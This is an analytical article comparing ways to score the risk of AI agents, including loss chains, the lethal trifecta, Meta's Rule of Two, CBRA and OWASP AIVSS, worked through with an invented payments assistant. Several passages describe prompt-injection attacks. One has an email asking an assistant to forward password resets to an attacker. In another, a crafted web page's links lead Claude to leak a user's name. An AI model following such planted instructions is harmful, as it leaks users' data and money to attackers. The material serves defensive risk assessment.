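The payments assistant now has ratings of 4 for autonomy, 4 for privilege, 5 for exposure, 3 for guardrails and 2 for monitoring. The team has to choose how to combine them into a single score, and that choice can change which of two agents ranks as riskier.

### Five ways to combine ratings

Five forms are common, and each makes a different assumption about how harm comes about.

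| Form | Result for the payments assistant | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 4 × 4 × 5 = 80 out of 125 | Harm needs every factor, and doubling one factor doubles the risk |
| Sum | 4 + 4 + 5 = 13 out of 15 | Each factor adds its own risk, whatever the others are |
| Maximum | 5 out of 5 | The worst factor alone sets the risk |
| Ratio | 80 / (3 × 2) = 13.3 | Each defence divides the risk by its rating |
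| All must hold | Dangerous: it reads outside text, has sensitive access and can act | Removing any one condition prevents the harm |

Two more invented agents show that the forms can produce different rankings. A payroll agent pays all salaries without approval and reads only the company's own staff records, so it rates 5 for autonomy, 5 for privilege and 1 for exposure. A purchasing agent rates 3 for all three. The product ranks the purchasing agent as riskier (27 against 25), while the sum (11 against 9) and the maximum (5 against 3) rank the payroll agent as riskier.

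There is a case for both rankings. Outsiders have almost no way to put text in front of the payroll agent, so they are unlikely to hijack it. But the agent could still pay everyone ten times their salary by mistake, and low exposure does nothing to prevent that.

### Where sums and maximums go wrong

When ratings are added together, low ones can cancel out a dangerous one. *AEGIS Risk Scoring Algorithm* (Tannenbaum, 2026) adds five numbers for each action an agent requests, and two of them can be negative. Suppose a trusted agent with a clean history queries a database of personal data in a development environment. Under the paper's tables, this action could score 5 for the agent, 10 for the query and 25 for the data, minus 10 for the environment and minus 10 for the history. The total is 20, and any action scoring 30 or less runs immediately. But if the database contains real people's data,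 a leak would harm them as much as a leak from the live system.

Sums can also make several moderate problems look like one severe problem. Palo Alto Networks' *Risk Severity Calculations*, the documentation for a security product, adds 100 points for each critical risk found on an agent and 25 for each medium one. An agent with three medium risks scores 75 and one with a single critical risk scores 100, but both get the label "High". Adding is reasonable if the three medium risks are separate ways to lose money, because the losses add up, but it makes less sense if they are three steps of the same attack.

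Averaging can also make an agent seem safer when it directs one more agent, even though it can still do everything it could do before. Palo Alto Networks scores an agent that directs others by adding the average of their scores to its own. An agent that scores 25 and directs agents scoring 70, 100 and 10 gets 25 + 60 = 85, which is "High". If it also directed a fourth agent scoring 0, the average would fall to 45 and the total to 70, which is only "Medium".

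A maximum avoids both cancelling and averaging, but it ignores everything except the worst rating. The payments assistant would score 5 for its exposure even if it could only sort invoices into folders. A maximum works better when it sets a floor under the score from another formula. For example, Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* uses a weighted sum to rate how easily attackers can compromise an agent, then raises the result to at least 4.8 out of 10 for any agent that reads untrusted content, can access internal data and can send data out. Without this floor, the sum could give too low a score to an agent with a narrow but critical weakness.

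### The chain behind a product

Multiplying makes sense when the numbers describe steps that must all happen before the company loses money. For an attack on the payments assistant, the chain is:

$$\text{yearly loss} = \text{hostile inputs} \times \text{chance of hijack} \times \text{chance guardrails miss} \times \text{chance of no reversal} \times \text{loss}$$

The earlier sections supplied invented figures for each term. In the simplest case, each hijack leads to one false payment of €5,000:

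- 50 hostile emails arrive in a year.
- Each has a 0.02 chance of hijacking the assistant, which gives 50 × 0.02 = 1 hijack a year.
- The guardrails miss a hijacked payment with a chance of 0.2, so 0.2 false payments a year go out.
- The company fails to reverse a payment with a chance of 0.5, which leaves 0.1 lost payments a year.
- At €5,000 each, the loss is €500 a year.

The €500 is an average. In most years the company would lose nothing to attackers, and about once every ten years it would lose €5,000.

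The 0.02 is invented but plausible. In the Gray Swan competition, Dziemian and colleagues found that three widely used strategies, such as impersonating someone with authority, each succeeded in about 3.4% of attempts on models from 2025. That rate would raise the yearly loss to €850.

The chances can be multiplied even if the steps are not independent, as long as each chance covers only the cases that got through the previous step, as the 0.5 for reversal does.

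Safety engineers have long used this calculation for chemical plants, where they call it layer of protection analysis. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) works through an example for Britain's Health and Safety Executive in which a fuel tank overflows and explodes. Workers fill the tank 50 times a year and connect the wrong tank once in 200 fillings, so this error happens 50 × 0.005 = 0.25 times a year. Three protective layers each fail one time in ten. An explosion also needs calm weather (a chance of 0.03) and something to ignite the fuel (0.8). Multiplying these gives 0.000006 explosions a year from this one error. The figures are illustrative, but each measures something that someone can check, such as the share of fillings that go to the wrong tank.

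A formula can multiply ratings without describing a chain. ARMO's likelihood formula, for example, multiplies exposure, autonomy and an "instrumentation gap". According to *AI Agents in the Cloud* (Rozen, 2026), the gap reflects how much of the agent's behaviour nobody can observe. With no gap, the formula gives a likelihood of zero, but a complete record of a theft doesn't stop the theft. Monitoring therefore belongs in the later terms of the chain.

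Attackers also differ from tank valves in that they react. Suppose the company switches to a model that halves the chance of a hijack to 0.01. If the attackers respond by sending 100 emails instead of 50, the expected loss is still €500. *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) examines a similar product used in US programmes to protect infrastructure from terrorists, and warns that its limitations can lead to poor decisions about where to spend on defences. The company should therefore re-estimate every term when it changes one.

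### Losses with no attacker

The chain for attacks leaves out the assistant's own mistakes. Suppose it gets one payment in 10,000 wrong, for example by paying an invoice twice. The guardrails mainly stop payments to unfamiliar accounts, so they fail to stop 80% of these mistakes, which usually go to a real supplier. The company fails to reverse half of the payments that go out, and each costs €5,000. These figures are invented too. The yearly loss from mistakes is:

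$$10{,}000 \times 0.0001 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 \times €5{,}000 = €2{,}000$$

The company can add the losses from the two causes, because either can happen without the other. The total is €500 + €2,000 = €2,500 a year, and mistakes account for 80% of that.

Multiplying by exposure does not account for this larger part of the expected loss. If the company closed the mailbox and let the assistant read only records written by staff, its exposure rating would fall from 5 to 1 and the product would fall by 80%. But the expected loss would fall by at most €500, or 20%, because the assistant would still make mistakes. A check for duplicate invoices that halved the share of mistakes getting through would save €1,000 a year without changing the exposure rating.

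Looking only at the worst cause would also be misleading. Chambers lists five causes of the tank explosion, including a faulty gauge and a valve that sticks open. To address the worst cause alone, the plant would need an extra safety system that fails no more than about one time in 60. To address all five, the system would need to fail no more than about one time in 220. Chambers, who had reviewed such studies for 20 years, often saw companies consider only one cause.

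Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, makes the same division for coding agents, separating accidental damage, such as deleting the wrong files, from prompt injection. A team that rates only one of them misses part of the agent's risk.

### How much one hijack can take

The €500 figure is based on one payment per hijack. But the assistant can make 480 payments in a working day, so a single hijack could cost far more.

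| What each hijack sends | Yearly loss from attacks | Yearly loss from mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| One payment of €5,000 | €500 | €2,000 |
| Payments up to a daily cap of €100,000 | €10,000 | €2,000 |
| 480 payments of €5,000 | €240,000 | €2,000 |

In the last case, closing the mailbox would save up to €240,000 a year and the duplicate check would still save €1,000. The best control therefore depends on how long a hijack would last and whether a cap applies. It can't be chosen from the ratings alone, because the assistant has the same exposure rating in all three rows.

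The chance of a hijack is also uncertain. *What to Require Before Trusting an Agent Risk Figure* (2026), published by Kovrr, a company that sells risk estimates, recommends calculating the result at plausible extremes and reporting the range. With one payment per hijack, a 0.1% chance gives a yearly loss of €25 from attacks, and a 10% chance gives €2,500, which is more than the loss from mistakes.

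Kovrr also recommends using measured detection times in the calculation, which can reverse a ranking based on permissions. Suppose an alarm stops the hijacked assistant after five minutes. At 60 payments an hour, it will have sent five payments of €5,000, or €25,000 in total. A second agent can pay only €500 at a time, but nobody checks on it for eight hours. At the same rate, it could send 480 payments, or €240,000, almost ten times as much.

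### Dividing by a defence rating

The shorthand divides risk by the ratings for guardrails and monitoring, so raising either rating from 1 to 2 halves the score, whatever the defence does. The table compares this with the share of harmful actions that could still get through under the guardrail scale.

| Guardrail rating | Harmful actions that still get through | Risk left after dividing by the rating |
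|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 50%, or unknown | 100% |
| 2 | At most 50% | 50% |
| 3 | At most 20% | 33% |
| 4 | At most 5% | 25% |
| 5 | At most 1% | 20% |

The two columns agree for a rating of 2 but differ at higher ratings. If a company improves its guardrails from stopping 95% of harmful actions to stopping 99%, the harm that gets through falls by four fifths, but the score falls by only one fifth. Even the best possible guardrails would leave 20% of the score in place. At the bottom of the scale, the score can instead overstate an improvement. It is cut in half when a filter goes from stopping 49% of harmful actions to stopping 50%.

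Changing the numbers on the scale would not fix this, because the same guardrail can work well against one cause and poorly against another. The rule on supplier accounts stops 80% of hijacked payments but only 20% of mistakes. It rates 3 against attackers and would rate 1 against mistakes, so no single rating can be accurate for both.

Dividing is sound when the divisor is a measured quantity. *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) Participant Training*, a course from the engineering consultancy Kenexis, uses a "risk reduction factor", which is 1 divided by the chance that a layer fails. A guardrail that misses 20% of hijacked payments has a factor of 1/0.2 = 5. If the company fails to reverse half of the remaining payments, reversal has a factor of 1/0.5 = 2. Without defences, attacks would cost the company 50 × 0.02 × €5,000 = €5,000 a year. Dividing that by 5 × 2 gives €500, the same result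 as the chain, whereas dividing by the ratings, 3 × 2, would give €833.

For mistakes, the factors are 1.25 and 2, which multiply to 2.5. The company would lose €5,000 a year to mistakes without defences, and dividing by 2.5 gives a loss of €2,000 a year with them.

### Counting approval twice

Autonomy is partly the absence of human approval, and approval is also a defence. If a clerk starts approving every payment, that can both lower the numerator of the shorthand and raise its denominator.

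The payments assistant currently scores 80 / (3 × 2) = 13.3. If a clerk had to approve every payment, its autonomy rating would fall from 4 to 2 and its score to 40 / 6 = 6.7. If the team also raised the guardrail rating from 3 to 4 because of the same clerk, the score would fall to 40 / 8 = 5, and anyone reading it would think the company had added two protections instead of one.

The chain avoids this because it has no separate term for autonomy. It counts the approval step once, as the chance that the clerk lets a false payment through. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the clerk refused the same share of false payments, the yearly loss from attacks would fall by about 14%, from €500 to €432, while the shorthand cuts the score by at least half. If the clerk refused 90%, the loss would fall to €50, but the same change in rating could represent either clerk.

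Autonomy can also increase the number of payments that go out before anyone checks them. This belongs in the loss term, and including it there is not double counting because it is a separate effect from the clerk's refusals.

The Kenexis course has a rule for chemical plants: "Don't take credit for the operator more than once." Published agent scores don't always follow it. Adversa AI rates approval gates under both the damage an agent can do and the strength of its defences. Its final score measures how much capability a company can take on, so one entry raises the score and the other lowers it. But a team that copied both ratings into the shorthand would count the same gates twice.

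Other pairs of factors can overlap, such as autonomy and write access in the AWS scopes that Huang criticised. Before combining ratings, the team can test for overlap by picking one change to the agent, such as adding an approval step, and noting which ratings it changes. If it changes two, the team should be able to name a separate effect for each.

### The lethal trifecta

An all-must-hold rule replaces ratings with yes-or-no conditions, each scored 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't. The product of these scores is 1 only if every condition holds.

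The best-known example comes from Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. An agent is open to data theft if it combines three properties:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content;
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out.

An email assistant can have all three through a single tool. In Willison's example, an attacker emails the assistant, claiming that its user wants his password-reset emails forwarded to the attacker and then deleted. If the assistant couldn't read private emails, there would be nothing to steal. If it couldn't read the attacker's message, it would never receive the instruction, and if it couldn't send anything, it couldn't forward the emails.

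Willison advises removing one of the properties rather than relying on a filter, and he calls stopping 95% of attacks a failing grade in web security. Attackers can keep trying until an attack gets past the filter, but an agent with no way to send data out can't leak it.

It can be hard to tell whether an agent lacks a property. In July 2026, Willison described an attack by Ayush Paul on the tool that Claude's chat app uses to read web pages. To stop Claude from hiding private data in a web address, Anthropic limited which addresses the tool could open. But Claude could still follow links on pages it had opened. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out its user's name by following the links one at a time. The attack also revealed the user's home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

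### Meta's Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only data theft. An attacker could also make an agent delete files or send money without learning anything private. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (October 31, 2025) extends the idea to such actions. It also draws on a 2019 rule for the Chromium browser. That rule, in *Chromium Docs*, lets programmers combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege (Willison, 2025).

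Under Meta's rule, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file, a booking or a bank balance. An agent that needs all three properties shouldn't act autonomously. It needs human approval or another reliable check.

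Meta illustrates the rule with Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. A spam email contains instructions for it to collect private messages and forward them to an attacker. Each permitted pair blocks this attack at a different point.

| Pair | How Email-Bot would work | Another of Meta's examples |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | It reads emails only from trusted senders, such as close friends | A coding agent changes production systems but filters its data by author |
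| A and C | It has no sensitive data or systems, for example because it runs in a test environment | A research agent browses the web in an isolated browser with no saved session data |
| A and B | It sends new emails only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | A travel assistant asks the user to confirm every booking or payment |

An agent can sometimes switch pairs during a session. Meta's example starts with A and C, so the agent can browse the internet but can't access internal systems. It then loses its ability to communicate and gains access to those systems, which leaves it with A and B. Meta describes this as a one-way switch. Text from the internet is still in the agent's context, so if the agent could communicate again, a planted instruction could make it send out data from the internal systems.

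Meta presents the rule as a way to avoid the most severe consequences of prompt injection. The rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges or less serious effects of injection, such as false information in a reply. A design that satisfies the rule can also fail, for instance if a user confirms a warning without reading it. Meta therefore recommends using the rule alongside least privilege and other layers of defence.

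The rule is also hard to satisfy without making agents less useful. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, McKerchar of the security company Sophos argues that people want agents that read private data, understand outside content and take action. Such agents have all three properties by design, so they need human supervision, even though human approval has limits.

### Untrusted input and the power to act

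Meta's original diagram labelled all three pairs "safe". Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, welcomed the rule but objected to that label for the pair A and C. An agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even if it has no access to private data. Willison added that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers access to any sensitive system, whether or not it contains private data. An agent without B may change state and communicate freely, but it may only use systems that don't matter to its user's security, such as those in an isolated test environment. Meta also changed the label on the pairs from "safe" to "lower risk".

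Ayzenberg's reply answers much of the objection, but it makes the rule depend heavily on what the company considers sensitive. Suppose an agent reads news sites and posts summaries on the company's public social media account. It has no private data, so a team might decide it has only properties A and C and let it run unsupervised. An attacker could still use it to publish a false profit warning. On Ayzenberg's reading, the account is a sensitive system, so the agent has all three properties.

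This makes B and C overlap, because most actions that could do serious harm involve an important system. For such actions, the rule is close to saying that an agent that reads untrusted text shouldn't take consequential actions without supervision. Willison still considered the Rule of Two the best practical advice at the time, given how easily adaptive attackers had beaten the published defences.

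Some people at Anthropic have since suggested that better checking can make all three properties acceptable together. In August 2026, after all 720 injection attempts against Claude Code's auto mode failed, Thariq Shihipar remarked that the announcement should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and described a possible attack in which the instructions for testing a piece of software include running a malicious program first. Rehberger's successful attack on auto mode supports that caution. Willison himself looked for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

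### The payments assistant under the Rule of Two

As first designed, the payments assistant had all three properties. It read emails from strangers, had access to the ledger and could send money without approval. Under Meta's rule, the company shouldn't have let it run unsupervised.

Accepting emails only from verified suppliers would move the assistant towards having only B and C, although an attacker could still take over a supplier's mailbox. Having a clerk approve every payment would leave it with only A and B. The company has instead added a rule that blocks payments to accounts not on a supplier's record. This resembles letting Email-Bot write only to trusted recipients, so the assistant arguably now has only A and B.

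That classification is only as reliable as the supplier records, and false accounts in those records already let through 20% of hijacked payments. It also doesn't cover the assistant's mistakes, which account for €2,000 of the €2,500 annual cost when each hijack leads to one payment.

The company can use the Rule of Two first, to reject designs before it has any figures. It can't use the rule to rank the remaining designs, since a one-cent payment and a €50,000 payment both count as a change of state. The company needs the chain to rank them, with separate terms for attacks and mistakes.

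## Scoring an agent with published schemes

The chain produces a yearly loss in euros for the payments assistant, but it needs figures that many companies don't have when they first assess an agent. Each published scheme instead provides a list of factors, a scale for rating them and a rule for combining the ratings, so a team can produce a score without measuring anything. However, the score depends heavily on which factors the scheme's designers chose.

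### Four ratings multiplied

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) multiplies four ratings:

$$\text{risk} = \text{criticality} \times \text{autonomy} \times \text{permission} \times \text{impact}$$

Each rating is 1 (low), 2 (medium) or 3 (high), so scores run from 1 to 81. The payments assistant could get these ratings:

| Factor | What it covers | Payments assistant | Rating |
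|---|---|---|---|
| Criticality | How much the company depends on the system | Clerks could pay the invoices if it failed | 2 |
| Autonomy | How far it can act without approval | It acts alone, but only up to €5,000 | 2 |
| Permission | What it can read, change, run or delegate | It can write to a live payment system | 3 |
| Impact | The most harm one adverse event could plausibly do | It could lose a lot of money but can't disable other systems | 2 |

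The score is 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 24.

A second assessor could follow the same guidance and get a much higher score. The Alliance advises raising the criticality rating of a system that controls payments, which would make that rating 3. It also associates high impact with harm that is difficult to undo. A stolen payment is usually hard to recover, so impact could also be 3. The score would then be 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 54.

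Neither number corresponds to a particular tier, because the Cloud Security Alliance describes its low, medium and high risk tiers in words and gives no numerical limits. Its medium tier includes an agent that negotiates with suppliers and orders stock, because managers could step in after a loss. Its high tier includes a trading agent that could lose millions of dollars in seconds. The payments assistant, which could lose €2.4 million in a day, falls somewhere between these two examples. A company using the score therefore has to set its own limits, preferably before scoring its agents.

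### An example that doesn't multiply

The Alliance's example of high risk is an agent that can change the access rules of a live system. The Alliance rates it 3, 2, 3 and 3, the same ratings the stricter assessor gave the payments assistant. It reports a score of 48, but the product of the four ratings is 54.

No four ratings from 1 to 3 multiply to 48. The number 48 has five prime factors (2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3), and each rating can have at most one of them, because the product of any two is at least 4.

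The 48 had already appeared in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk*, a preview from October 2025, and was still on the scheme's web page in late November 2026. The page also mentions a five-point scale, although the scoring table stops at 3. Ratings of 4, 3, 2 and 2 on a five-point scale would give 48, so the number may come from an earlier draft.

The mistake has little practical effect. Only 15 scores are possible, and none lies between 36 and 54, so a company that treated every agent scoring 48 or more as high risk would sort its agents exactly as it would with a limit of 54. But a team that checks its spreadsheet against the published example will find a discrepancy, and should trust the spreadsheet.

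### Exposure and defences in CBRA

None of the four factors covers how easily an outsider can put text in front of the agent, because the Cloud Security Alliance bases the assessment on the worst that could happen if the system makes a mistake or someone misuses it. It does so because threats change while the possible consequences stay much the same.

This approach helps with agents such as the payroll agent, because low exposure can't pull their scores down. Its disadvantage is that the score doesn't fall when the company reduces an agent's exposure. The payments assistant would still score 24 if it accepted email only from verified suppliers.

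Leaving out exposure can also change the tier. The Alliance gives a tightly confined agent that sorts a user's inbox and drafts replies as an example of low risk, because the user would probably notice a bad draft. That rating is reasonable as long as the agent can only draft replies. If it could also send them, it would have all three properties of the lethal trifecta.

Defences have no factor of their own either. They count only by lowering the other ratings, and some can lower more than one, as when the ability to roll back an action counts towards both lower autonomy and lower impact. The Alliance also defines impact as the harm possible given the agent's autonomy and permissions, so changing either can change the impact rating.

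Suppose a clerk has to approve every payment. Assessors might score this same approval step differently. One might leave autonomy at 2, because the middle level already describes an agent that acts with approvals, and the score would stay at 24. Another might lower autonomy to 1, for a score of 12. A third might lower both autonomy and impact to 1, for a score of 6.

The Alliance presents multiplication as a strength because small improvements to guardrails or permissions can reduce the total considerably. Lowering a rating from 2 to 1 halves the score, and lowering one from 3 to 2 cuts it by a third, but the real risk may fall by much more or much less. The Alliance also recommends keeping the four ratings next to the total. A score of 24 always consists of one 3 and three 2s, but the 3 could be for the assistant's permissions or for another system's criticality, and these call for different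 measures.

### A score for the flaw

The Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, rates a particular security flaw in an agent. It takes a standard score for the flaw and raises it according to the agent's features. Version 0.8 came out on March 19, 2026, as Huang (2026) reports in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*.

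The standard score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. An assessor answers fixed questions about the flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over the internet, whether the attacker needs an account, whether a user has to do something first, and how badly the flaw could affect the secrecy, accuracy and availability of data and systems. AIVSS requires CVSS version 4.0, in which the assessor rates these effects twice, once for the system that has the flaw and once for any other systems the damage could spread to. The second set of ratings matters for agents because their tools often connect them to other systems.

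As OWASP explains in version 0.5 of AIVSS, the CVSS calculator places each combination of answers in a group of similar severity. The base score is the score that experts gave the group, based on its worst case, minus a little if the combination is milder.

In one of OWASP's examples, an agent that anyone can reach online, and that can run code and access internal development tools, has a base score of 9.4. In another, a flaw that lets an attacker gradually steer an assistant into giving inaccurate answers has a base score of 2.1.

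### Ten features of the agent

AIVSS then rates ten features of the agent. Each gets 0 if it is absent, 0.5 if it is limited and 1 if it is fully present.

| Factor | What earns a full point | Payments assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | It acts in live or critical systems without a person's approval | 1 |
| Tools | It has broad, powerful tools | 0.5 |
| Language | Ordinary text directly drives its planning and actions | 1 |
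| Context | Many signals from its surroundings drive its decisions | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Its behaviour varies a lot and has weak limits | 1 |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it took an action | 1 |
| Persistence | It remembers things from one session to the next | 0 |
| Identity | It can take on different roles while running | 0 |
| Multi-agent | It works in a complex group of agents | 0 |
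| Self-modification | It can change its own tools or control flow, or write and run code | 0 |

The assistant's total is 5. It gets half a point for tools because it can move money but has only three narrow tools. It gets a full point for opacity because its log records payments but not the reasons for them.

The features add an uplift to the base score:

$$\text{uplift} = (10 - \text{base}) \times \frac{\text{factor sum}}{10} \times \text{threat multiplier}$$

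The first term is the gap between the base score and the maximum of 10. The factor sum determines how much of that gap the agent's features fill. The threat multiplier is 1.0 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP recommends 0.97 by default because attacks on agents are often plain text, and turning a demonstration into a real attack takes little work.

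The last step applies a mitigation factor for the company's defences:

$$\text{score} = (\text{base} + \text{uplift}) \times \text{mitigation factor}$$

This factor is 1.0 for weak or no defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. OWASP assumes 1.0 unless the assessor can show otherwise. A defence counts as strong only if it works consistently under real conditions and has been validated. The company has tested the payments assistant's supplier-account rule only on a fixed set of emails, so the defence is partial.

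### Scoring the hidden instruction

Suppose the flaw that lets a planted email trigger false payments has a base score of 6.0. (This figure is invented, as are the assistant's ratings.) The calculation is:

- The gap is 10 − 6.0 = 4.0.
- The uplift is 4.0 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 1.94.
- The score before defences is 6.0 + 1.94 = 7.94.
- The final score is 7.94 × 0.83 = 6.59, which rounds to 6.6.

OWASP's bands are Low up to 3.9, Medium from 4.0, High from 7.0 and Critical from 9.0. The flaw is therefore Medium. Without the rule on accounts, it would score 7.9, which is High.

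If a clerk approved every payment, the autonomy factor would drop from 1 to 0 and the factor sum would drop to 4. The assistant could no longer pay anyone on its own, but its score would fall only from 6.6 to 6.3 because autonomy is one of ten equally weighted factors. Giving the assistant a long-term memory would raise the score by the same amount, whether or not an attacker could use the memory to steal money. OWASP lists the factors that matter most for each kind of attack, but the formula gives them no extra weight.

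How much each factor adds also depends on the base score. Before defences are counted, a full point on a factor adds about 0.77 to a base of 2.1, 0.39 to a base of 6.0 and 0.06 to a base of 9.4. The agent's features therefore count most when the flaw is mildest. This fits poorly with OWASP's description of them as a "force multiplier", because a multiplier would add more to a severe flaw than to a mild one. The benefit of the formula is that the score can never exceed 10.

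At the other extreme, a flaw with a base score of 0, combined with the assistant's features and partial defences, would still score 10 × 0.5 × 0.97 × 0.83 = 4.0, which is just enough for Medium.

### The limit on what defences can do

Strong defences multiply the score by 0.67, so a flaw with strong defences can score at most 6.7, which is Medium. With partial defences the maximum is 8.3, so the flaw can't be Critical. A single judgment about the defences can therefore move the worst possible flaw from Critical to Medium.

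No defence can remove more than a third of the AIVSS score. Suppose the company improved its rule on accounts until it stopped 99.9% of hijacked payments instead of 80%, and confirmed this in tests with adaptive attackers. The expected loss from attacks would fall to one two-hundredth of its previous level, but the score would fall only from 6.6 to 5.3.

OWASP argues that some risk always remains, because agents behave in unpredictable ways that even validated defences can't fully guard against. It calls the 0.67 floor provisional. The designers chose it by consensus and plan to adjust it once companies report how well defences work in practice.

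OWASP's argument supports some floor above zero, but it gives no reason to choose 0.67 over 0.3 or 0.1. The argument is also about risk from the agent's features, while the mitigation factor reduces the base score as well. With strong defences, the payments assistant scores 5.3, below its base score of 6.0, although OWASP describes the base score as the floor for the risk.

Approval can count twice here too. A clerk who approves every payment lowers the autonomy factor, and an assessor might also upgrade the defences from partial to strong because of the same clerk. The score would then be 5.1 instead of 6.3. Logging can also count twice, since good logs reduce opacity and might be treated as a defence.

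### OWASP's own examples

OWASP scored one scenario for each of the ten risks it considers most important for agents. All ten scores assume a threat multiplier of 0.97 and no effective defences. Five of them show the pattern:

| Scenario | Base score | Factor sum | AIVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker takes over an agent that directs all the others | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| A criminal uses a deepfaked identity to extort a chief executive | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
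| False data makes a water-treatment agent shut off a city's supply | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| Missing logs make it impossible to reconstruct an incident | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| An attacker gradually steers an assistant into inaccurate answers | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 |

The ten base scores range from 2.1 to 9.4 and cover all four bands. The AIVSS scores range only from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven flaws rated Critical and three High. High scores are expected because OWASP chose serious risks, but a team with ten such findings would get little help in deciding which to fix first. Strong defences would narrow the range further, to between 4.7 and 6.7, and all ten flaws would be rated Medium.

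Most of the last scenario's 7.1 score comes from the agent's features, so OWASP advises restricting the agent, for example by shortening its memory or adding human oversight, instead of concentrating on the flaw. This is good advice for prompt injection, which nobody can yet patch. Even a team that doubts the final score can use the factor sum to guide these restrictions.

The examples also show how much room the ratings leave for judgment. All ten agents get a full point for opacity, so that factor doesn't distinguish them. In another scenario, an employee poisons the database that a public-relations agent relies on, and OWASP gives the agent a full point for self-modification because the text it retrieves changes its knowledge. But OWASP's scale reserves a full point for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or write and run code. A 0 for that factor would lower the score from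 8.9 to 8.4 but leave it in the same band, and OWASP tells assessors to go by the band, not the decimal.

### From an average to an uplift

Version 0.5 had a simpler formula:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{base} + \text{factor sum}}{2} \times \text{threat multiplier}$$

The payments assistant would have scored (6.0 + 5) / 2 × 0.97 = 5.3. That formula has no mitigation factor, so its result should be compared with 7.9, the assistant's score in version 0.8 before defences. The difference moves the flaw from Medium to High, although the assistant has not changed.

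OWASP chose the average because it was easy to follow and because the designers considered the flaw and the agent's features equally important. But averaging understated serious flaws in simple agents. A flaw with a base score of 9.4 in an agent with a factor sum of 2 would have scored 5.5, or Medium. In version 0.8 it scores 9.5 before defences are counted, because the features can only add to the base score.

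The new formula gives less weight to the agent's features when a flaw is severe. Under the average, removing full autonomy lowered any score by about 0.5. In version 0.8, before defences are counted, removing it lowers the score by about 0.4 if the base score is 6.0 and by less than 0.1 if the base score is 9.4.

OWASP also changed the list of factors, replacing goal-driven planning with the use of natural language. It had planned to release version 1.0 after 0.5, but instead released 0.8, which appears to be the latest. A team that tracks AIVSS scores over time should record the version used for each score and rescore old findings when it switches versions.

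### Scoring one action at a time

CBRA and AIVSS produce a score that stands until someone reassesses the agent. Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, propose scoring each action before the agent carries it out. A language model rates the action from 0 to 1 on several dimensions, such as consent, privacy and reversibility. Where a dimension applies in more than one context, the model rates each context separately. The score is a weighted average on a scale from 0 to 100:

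$$\gamma = 100 \times \frac{\sum_d u_d \sum_c p_{c|d}\, s_{c,d}}{\sum_d u_d}$$

Here $s_{c,d}$ is the rating for dimension $d$ in context $c$, $p_{c|d}$ is the weight of that context within the dimension, and $u_d$ is the weight of the dimension. As example limits, Satta Chiris and Mishra let an agent proceed automatically when the score is below 30, add safeguards from 30 to 60, and ask a person when it is above 60.

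In the worked example, a web agent is about to submit a user's personal data to open an account on an untrusted site. The action scores 0.80 for consent, 0.72 for autonomy and 0.55 for reversibility, and 58 overall. The agent therefore pauses, asks the user which email address to use and verifies the user's identity before it submits the form.

A weighted average can hide a single severe rating. Suppose the payments assistant is about to pay a new account, and the action gets 1.0 for reversibility because the money couldn't be recovered, but only 0.1 on each of four other dimensions. With equal weights, the score is 100 × (1.0 + 4 × 0.1) / 5 = 28, and the payment goes out automatically.

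Satta Chiris and Mishra anticipate this problem with a second measure, 200 times the standard deviation of the ratings. It runs from 0, when all the ratings are equal, to 100, when they are as far apart as possible. It is 72 for the payment. They recommend reviewing the outlying ratings when the average is low but the spread is high. But the example limits use only the average, so a team would have to add a rule for the spread.

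The score describes the risk without defences, because the system chooses them afterwards in response to the score. Its accuracy also depends on the model that assigns the ratings. Satta Chiris and Mishra acknowledge that models can give different answers to questions with the same meaning, and they bring in a person when the ratings are uncertain. Their case study lists benefits, such as fewer unintended registrations, but gives no measurements. For the payments assistant, a planted email might also influence the rating if the scoring model reads it too.

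### One high rating decides the tier

Under the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, a team rates an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, action authority, blast radius, reversibility and data sensitivity. A single 3 puts the agent in the high-risk tier, as does autonomy level L5, at which the user can only watch the agent or shut it off. The framework doesn't average the ratings, on the grounds that no number of low-risk properties should offset one high-risk property.

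The decision-support agent in their example averages only 1.42, but it is high risk because it handles regulated data and so gets a 3 for data sensitivity.

The rules also refer to the average rating, but it never changes the tier, even though it is meant to help separate medium from low risk. An agent is low risk only if all its ratings are 1, in which case the average is also 1. If any rating is 2 or 3, the highest rating already puts the agent in the medium or high tier. A team can therefore ignore the average and use only the highest rating and the autonomy level.

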